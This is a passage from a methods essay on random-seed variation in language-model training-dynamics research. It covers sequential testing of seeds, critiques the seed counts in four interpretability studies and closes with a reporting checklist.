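*Signal and Noise* tests this for benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it divides the standard deviation of the scores at a run's last checkpoints by their mean, and compares the result with the variation between 1B models trained from different seeds. Benchmarks that fluctuate more within a run also vary more between runs. The fluctuations within a run account for 82 percent of the differences between benchmarks in sensitivity to initial weights, and 86 percent of the differences in sensitivity to data order.

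The correlation makes the method useful for choosing a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equal in size. It would be just as high if every between-seed spread were three times the fluctuation. A team that wants to calculate how many seeds it needs still has to run a few to find the ratio of spread to fluctuation.

The number of checkpoints also matters. In a 7B model, estimating fluctuation from 20 checkpoints usually gave nearly the same result as using 30, but the 20 were a subset of the 30, so the two estimates could hardly differ by much. If scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20 percent of the true value 78 percent of the time.

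Variation between checkpoints cannot replace variation between seeds when a study measures onsets. A structure has only one onset per run, and fluctuations around it show only how precisely a researcher can date it. Suppose a head's score rises by 1 over 1,000 steps and fluctuates by 0.02. The onset date is then uncertain by about 20 steps, but the head may form thousands of steps later in a run with another seed. A run that never learns a skill is even more misleading. Its score can stay close to zero at every checkpoint, which suggests almost no variation, even if half of the other seeds learn the skill.

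### Adding seeds in stages

A team that doesn't know how many seeds it needs may train a few, test the result, and train more if the test isn't significant. Without a correction, this produces too many false positives, because the team trains more seeds after a non-significant result but stops after a significant one.

Suppose that two recipes have the same average onset and the team knows the spread. The team trains ten seeds per group and tests at the 5 percent level. If the difference isn't significant, it adds ten more per group and tests all twenty. The chance of a false positive is 5 percent after the first test and 8.3 percent after the second. With four such tests at equal intervals it is 12.6 percent, and with ten it is 19 percent. A team that keeps adding seeds and testing for long enough is certain to find a false significant difference.

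The remedy is to fix the number of tests and their thresholds before training. The Bonferroni correction also works but is stricter than necessary. Pocock's rule accounts for the data that successive tests share and gives a threshold of 2.9 percent for each of two equally spaced tests or 1.8 percent for each of four. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping much harder. For two tests, it requires a p-value below 0.5 percent at the first and 4.8 percent at the second, so the final test loses almost no power. These thresholds assume the spread is known. With only a few seeds, a team should simulate its planned t-tests on runs with no real difference and adjust the thresholds until 5 percent of the simulated studies give a false positive.

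The savings depend on the size of the shift. In the 14M example from PolyPythias, a fixed plan needs 23 seeds per group to detect a shift of 3,000 steps. A staged plan with Pocock's rule might train 13 per group and add another 13 if necessary. If the shift is 3,000 steps, the staged study stops at the first test nearly half the time and uses about 20 seeds per group on average. If the shift is 6,000 steps, it almost always stops after 13. If there is no shift, it nearly always needs all 26, three more than the fixed plan.

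The team can reduce that loss by agreeing to stop if the first stage makes a significant result unlikely. This loses some power but doesn't raise the false positive rate. The team can also use the first stage to re-estimate the spread and revise the number of seeds. This hardly changes the false positive rate, as long as nobody looks at the difference between the groups while doing it.

Staging takes more calendar time, since the second batch can't start until the team has analysed the first. It also exaggerates the shift when a study stops early. In the 14M plan, the difference has to exceed about 3,000 steps to be significant at the first test, so a true shift of 1,500 steps would appear at least twice as large if the study stopped there.

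### Matching savings to claims

| Saving | Claims it suits | Claims it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping runs early | When an early structure forms, in what order, and how an intervention shifts it | Success by the end of training, late formation, later loss of a structure, late outliers |
| Reusing released suites | Spread of onsets and success probability under the released recipe | Effects of a new recipe or missing size, differences smaller than the checkpoint spacing |
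| Changing only weights or only data order | Whether a structure's timing or location depends on one of the two | Total between-seed spread, and any fine ranking of the two sources from three runs each |
| Reinitialising part of a model | How reliably a trained model learns or relearns a skill | When inherited structures form, how much fully independent runs differ |
| Using fluctuations within a run | Which benchmarks give steady scores | Spread of onsets, success probability, frequency of outliers |
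| Adding seeds in stages | Whether two recipes differ, especially when the difference may be large | The exact size of a shift after an early stop, and any significance claim if the team sets the rule afterwards |

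## Judging a finished study by its seeds

A finished study usually makes several claims, and the number of runs behind each can vary widely. A paper with forty models may have only one that bears on its most interesting result. It helps to judge each claim separately by counting the runs that could have contradicted it.

Four recent papers serve as examples of how to judge a study by its seeds. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the training settings that determine when induction heads form. *Start Making Sense(s)* measured when the heads that help a model distinguish two senses of a word emerge. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped how the internal organisation of a 3-million-parameter model develops. *Through the Looking Glass* counted how many parts of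 a finished model a single prediction depends on.

| Study | Main analysis | Additional runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | One run for each combination of size and training settings | Two more seeds for six settings |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* | One 14M and one 410M model | Nine more seeds at 14M, for part of the analysis |
| Wang and colleagues | One seed | Three more seeds, for part of the analysis |
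| *Through the Looking Glass* | One model of GPT-2 size | Seven more seeds, three of them excluded, and twelve released models |

### Many settings with few seeds

Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size B (sequences per training step) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). They trained models of 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens each and added six Pythia models. To date the onset, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the prefix-matching score and took the first bend. In the 35 models they used for the fit, the onset followed

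steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

They then trained two more seeds for six of the settings. Their appendix lists the averages and standard deviations without units, but the values fit the formula if they are base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. The table converts them on that assumption.

| Batch, context | Log onset, mean ± spread | Onset in steps | Spread in tokens | Checkpoint spacing in tokens |
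|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 4.308 ± 0.060 | 20,300 | 2.9 million | 10 million |
| 16, 256 | 3.828 ± 0.064 | 6,700 | 4.1 million | 10 million |
| 16, 1,024 | 3.507 ± 0.029 | 3,200 | 3.5 million | 10 million |
| 16, 2,048 | 3.458 ± 0.008 | 2,900 | 1.7 million | 10 million |
| 128, 1,024 | 2.987 ± 0.023 | 970 | 6.7 million | 100 million |
| 512, 1,024 | 2.910 ± 0.034 | 810 | 33 million | 100 million |

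Three seeds give only a very rough estimate of the spread in any one setting, but the six settings can be pooled if the relative spread is the same in all of them. The pooled estimate is about 10 percent of the onset, with a 95 percent interval from 7 to 17 percent. The eighteen runs give a slightly better estimate than ten seeds in one setting would.

The main effect is much larger than the spread between seeds. At a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 moves the onset from step 3,200 to step 810, and one run per setting would have been enough to detect this. The extra seeds are more useful for checking the exact formula. It predicts that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens brings the onset forward by 35 percent, but the averages differ by only 11 percent. It also predicts that raising the batch size from 128 to 512 brings the onset forward by 40 percent,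 but the averages differ by 16 percent. Both gaps are larger than the spread between seeds can easily explain, so the formula probably overstates the effect of very large steps. Aoyama and colleagues also note that the onset changes little beyond a batch size of 128.

The spread across seeds is smaller than the checkpoint spacing in every row. A segmented fit can place the bend between two checkpoints, but the bend's position then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. All three seeds share the same checkpoints, so the fit could misplace the bend in the same direction for all of them, and the spread would not reveal the error.

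The paper also reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens. Tokens are steps multiplied by batch size and context size, so the predicted and observed values share a known factor that raises the correlation. For onsets measured in steps, the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation in settings held out from the fit, which is still a good result.

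According to the abstract, the onset is also "agnostic to model size". The evidence is a size coefficient close to zero, with a 95 percent interval from −0.130 to 0.125. For a model ten times larger, this interval allows an onset anywhere from 26 percent earlier to 33 percent later. When Aoyama and colleagues dated the onset by how highly the model ranks the correct token, the interval allowed a tenfold larger model to take more than twice as many steps. The result rules out a strong effect of size on the onset as dated by the prefix-matching score, but not a moderate one.

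They also make a claim about whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 models on text with controlled repetition, one for each combination of how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it. Heads formed only above a clear boundary. Far from the boundary, neighbouring models give the same result, so they effectively serve as repeats. Close to it, some seeds may succeed where others fail, as in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

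In one setting near the boundary, Aoyama and colleagues also compared six artificial languages in which each word affects the next. Heads formed only in the language that had both word categories and a natural distribution of word frequencies, so they conclude that these two properties matter near the boundary. If neither property mattered and each language had a one-in-six chance of forming heads, there would be a 40 percent chance of heads forming in exactly one language, and a 7 percent chance of them forming only in that particular language. The result suggests that the properties matter, and training these small models with a few more seeds could settle the question.

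### Same timing, different layer

*Start Making Sense(s)* uses pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and people's ratings of how closely the two meanings of "lamb" are related. The model's score is the share of the variation in these ratings that its internal representations explain. In the main 14M model, the score jumped around steps 1,000 and 2,000. At about that time, two heads in layer 3 began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

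All nine additional 14M seeds showed sharp changes in the score at similar checkpoints, and the largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Counting the main model, all ten runs had this timing, so the upper limit on the exception rate is 26 percent. That is enough to conclude that the heads develop at this stage in most 14M seeds. But there is no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so differences of several hundred steps in onset could go undetected.

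The most attentive head was in layer 3 in roughly half of the nine seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Nine seeds are enough to show that this head is not always in layer 3, but too few to estimate how often it is. If the split was five to four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share in layer 3 runs from 21 to 86 percent.

The paper's causal tests cover only the two original models. In the 14M model, disabling the layer 3 heads reduced the score more than disabling two other heads in that layer, by a difference of about 21 percent of the original score. In the 410M model, disabling the selected heads had an effect about a thirtieth as large in absolute terms.

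The least certain claim compares the two sizes. Several heads in the 410M model kept attending to the helpful word when the researchers moved it or changed its part of speech, while no head in the 14M model passed both tests. The paper suggests that larger models may contain more general heads, but with one model per size, the difference could come from the seed. The 410M model also has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so the best head in the larger model was chosen from 16 times as many candidates. The other nine 410M seeds are already public, and repeating the tests on them would require no training.

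### One seed studied closely

Wang and colleagues trained four small transformers, each with two layers of eight attention heads, using different initial weights and data orders. For each token in its context, they calculated a "susceptibility" for every head, which measures how the prediction of that token varies, relative to the overall loss, when the head's weights vary. This gives each token sixteen numbers. They then used UMAP, a method that places similar points close together, to map 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints.

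In seed 1, the map is long and thin, and tokens of the same kind form bands along it. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence separate from the rest while the induction heads form. A group of spaces and line breaks detaches from the main body by step 9,000 and later rejoins it. The researchers call this group the "spacing fin" and suggest that the model has learned to count consecutive spaces.

Wang and colleagues examined seed 1 more closely than the other three seeds. All four maps have similar bands and a spacing fin. The researchers discovered the fin in seed 1, so only the other three seeds test whether it recurs. It appeared in all three, which puts the upper limit on the exception rate at 63 percent. This makes an accident of one seed less likely, but the researchers call the overall layout "universal", which is too strong for four runs that they compared mainly by eye.

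The fin's history varied more between seeds than its presence did. The group of tokens detached in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Based on those four seeds alone, the share of seeds in which it detaches could be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent. Timing may also explain part of the difference. The four checkpoints match the stages of training in seed 1, but those stages begin at slightly different steps in the other seeds, so a brief separation in seed 3 could fall between two checkpoints. To check, the researchers could define in advance how far apart the groups must be to count as detached, then apply that definition at many checkpoints in every seed.

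The number of induction heads also varies, with two in seeds 1 and 4 and one in each of the others.

A paper that illustrates its findings with one seed should explain how the team chose it. The best of eight seeds is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the clearest example can make a weak pattern look strong. Wang and colleagues largely avoid this problem by printing the maps of all four seeds and describing where they differ.

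### Failed runs and the rule for excluding them

*Through the Looking Glass* excluded its three failed seeds based on their perplexity. It set that rule before measuring how easy the models were to interpret, and its table includes all eight runs. No run has a perplexity between 19.7 and 21.6, so any cutoff in that range would exclude the same three.

The order of these steps matters because failed models can look unusually easy to interpret, so a researcher who picks the most interpretable model may pick a failed one. One of the paper's measures is how well a component's weights reveal which inputs activate it. The five converged seeds score between 33.6 and 38.4 on this measure, and the three failures score between 40.7 and 49.2. In the worst failure, a single component appears to account for an entire prediction.

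The average over all eight runs is 39.5, higher than any converged run and lower than any failed one. An average training curve can mislead in the same way, so it helps to check the individual curves. *Start Making Sense(s)* plots its average on top of the nine individual curves, and the average is a fair summary there because the seeds change at similar steps.

Without a fixed rule, dropping seeds can create a result. If eight scores are normally distributed, removing the lowest three raises the average by 0.55 standard deviations and makes the remaining runs look more consistent. A rule based on perplexity is safer than one based on the result, but it can still bias the result if the two are related, as they are here. The solution is to report the results with and without the excluded runs.

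Excluding failed runs also narrows the claim to runs that converge. How often this recipe converges is a separate question, and three failures in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate from 9 to 76 percent.

The paper's main result is that a few components are enough to produce a prediction. In the one model it studies most closely, the median across 115 predictions is eight components out of 46,080. Twelve models trained by other teams give better support for the wider claim that such small sets are common in transformers. In those models, the number ranges from two to sixteen. They differ in size, data and architecture, so they test the wider claim more broadly than additional seeds could, but they don't show how much the number varies between seeds when the training recipe stays the same.

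### What the error bars measure

Narrow error bars can come from many test items instead of many runs. *Through the Looking Glass* plots how often removing components changes a prediction, with 95 percent bands calculated by resampling the predictions. Wang and colleagues show standard deviations over ten draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. Both papers label these correctly, but a reader who skips the caption could mistake them for variation between models, which neither figure measures.

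A table of p-values can have the same problem. For the ablations in the 14M model, *Start Making Sense(s)* reports an effect of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.001, from a regression over the checkpoints of one run. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so they are not independent observations even of that model.

A reader can tell what an error bar measures by asking whether more prompts or more runs would shorten it. Only a bar that shrinks mainly with more runs measures uncertainty about the training recipe.

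### Bethard's count of risky uses

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 papers from 2015 to 2021 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Bethard found the papers in June 2021 by searching for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". He classified 48 of them, or 56 percent, as making risky use of seeds, and found no sign of improvement over the years.

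| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | Safe |
| Combining several models | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
| Fixing a single seed | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

Bethard considers his estimate conservative, because a paper that never mentions seeds probably used only one and wouldn't have appeared in his search.

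However, his categories don't transfer directly to training-dynamics experiments. He objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed because a method can also be run with other learning rates and batch sizes, and seeds cover only a small part of that range. This is a good objection to the claim that one architecture is generally better than another, but not to a claim about one fixed recipe, for which different seeds are the right sample.

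Choosing the best seed is reasonable for someone who wants a good model, but it would spoil a study of when a structure usually forms. Measuring sensitivity to the seed is the use of seeds closest to training dynamics, and only 12 of the 85 papers did it.

### A reporting checklist

Running more seeds can't fix an unfair comparison. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a training method that had appeared to beat a standard one by 0.031 nats. The released code had stored the standard method's weights at lower numerical precision, which would have handicapped it in every seed. With higher precision, the advantage shrank to 0.009 nats, and with longer training it reversed.

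They also set a good example of how to report seeds in their own experiments, which use models from 360M to 3.1B parameters. They say that each seed sets the initial weights and the data order, and name the one experiment where it doesn't set the order. An appendix gives the number of seeds, the loss for each seed, and intervals for the paired differences.

A study that dates structures during training should report the following:

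- **Seeds per size.** Give the number for every model size and setting, including those with only one run. "Three seeds" in an abstract may apply to a small part of the study.
- **What each seed varied.** State whether it changed the initial weights, the data order or both. *Start Making Sense(s)* describes the Pythia seeds as training on an identical sequence of batches, although the packing of the text differs between them.
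- **Failures.** List every run that started, the rule for excluding any of them and when the team fixed that rule. Count runs that never formed the structure separately from those that crashed.
- **Onset criterion.** Give the score, the threshold or fitting method, and the prompts. Report whether the conclusion changes under another reasonable criterion.
- **Checkpoint spacing.** Give the spacing around the onset in the same unit as the spread between seeds, so that readers can see which is larger.
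- **Every run plotted.** Draw each seed as its own line or point, even if the figure also shows an average. State what the error bars cover and how the team chose any run that appears alone.
- **A claim that fits the seed count.** With one run, write that the structure formed in this model at this step. With three that agree, write that it formed in all three. "In most seeds" takes at least five runs that all agree, and a claim about larger models needs runs at more than one size.
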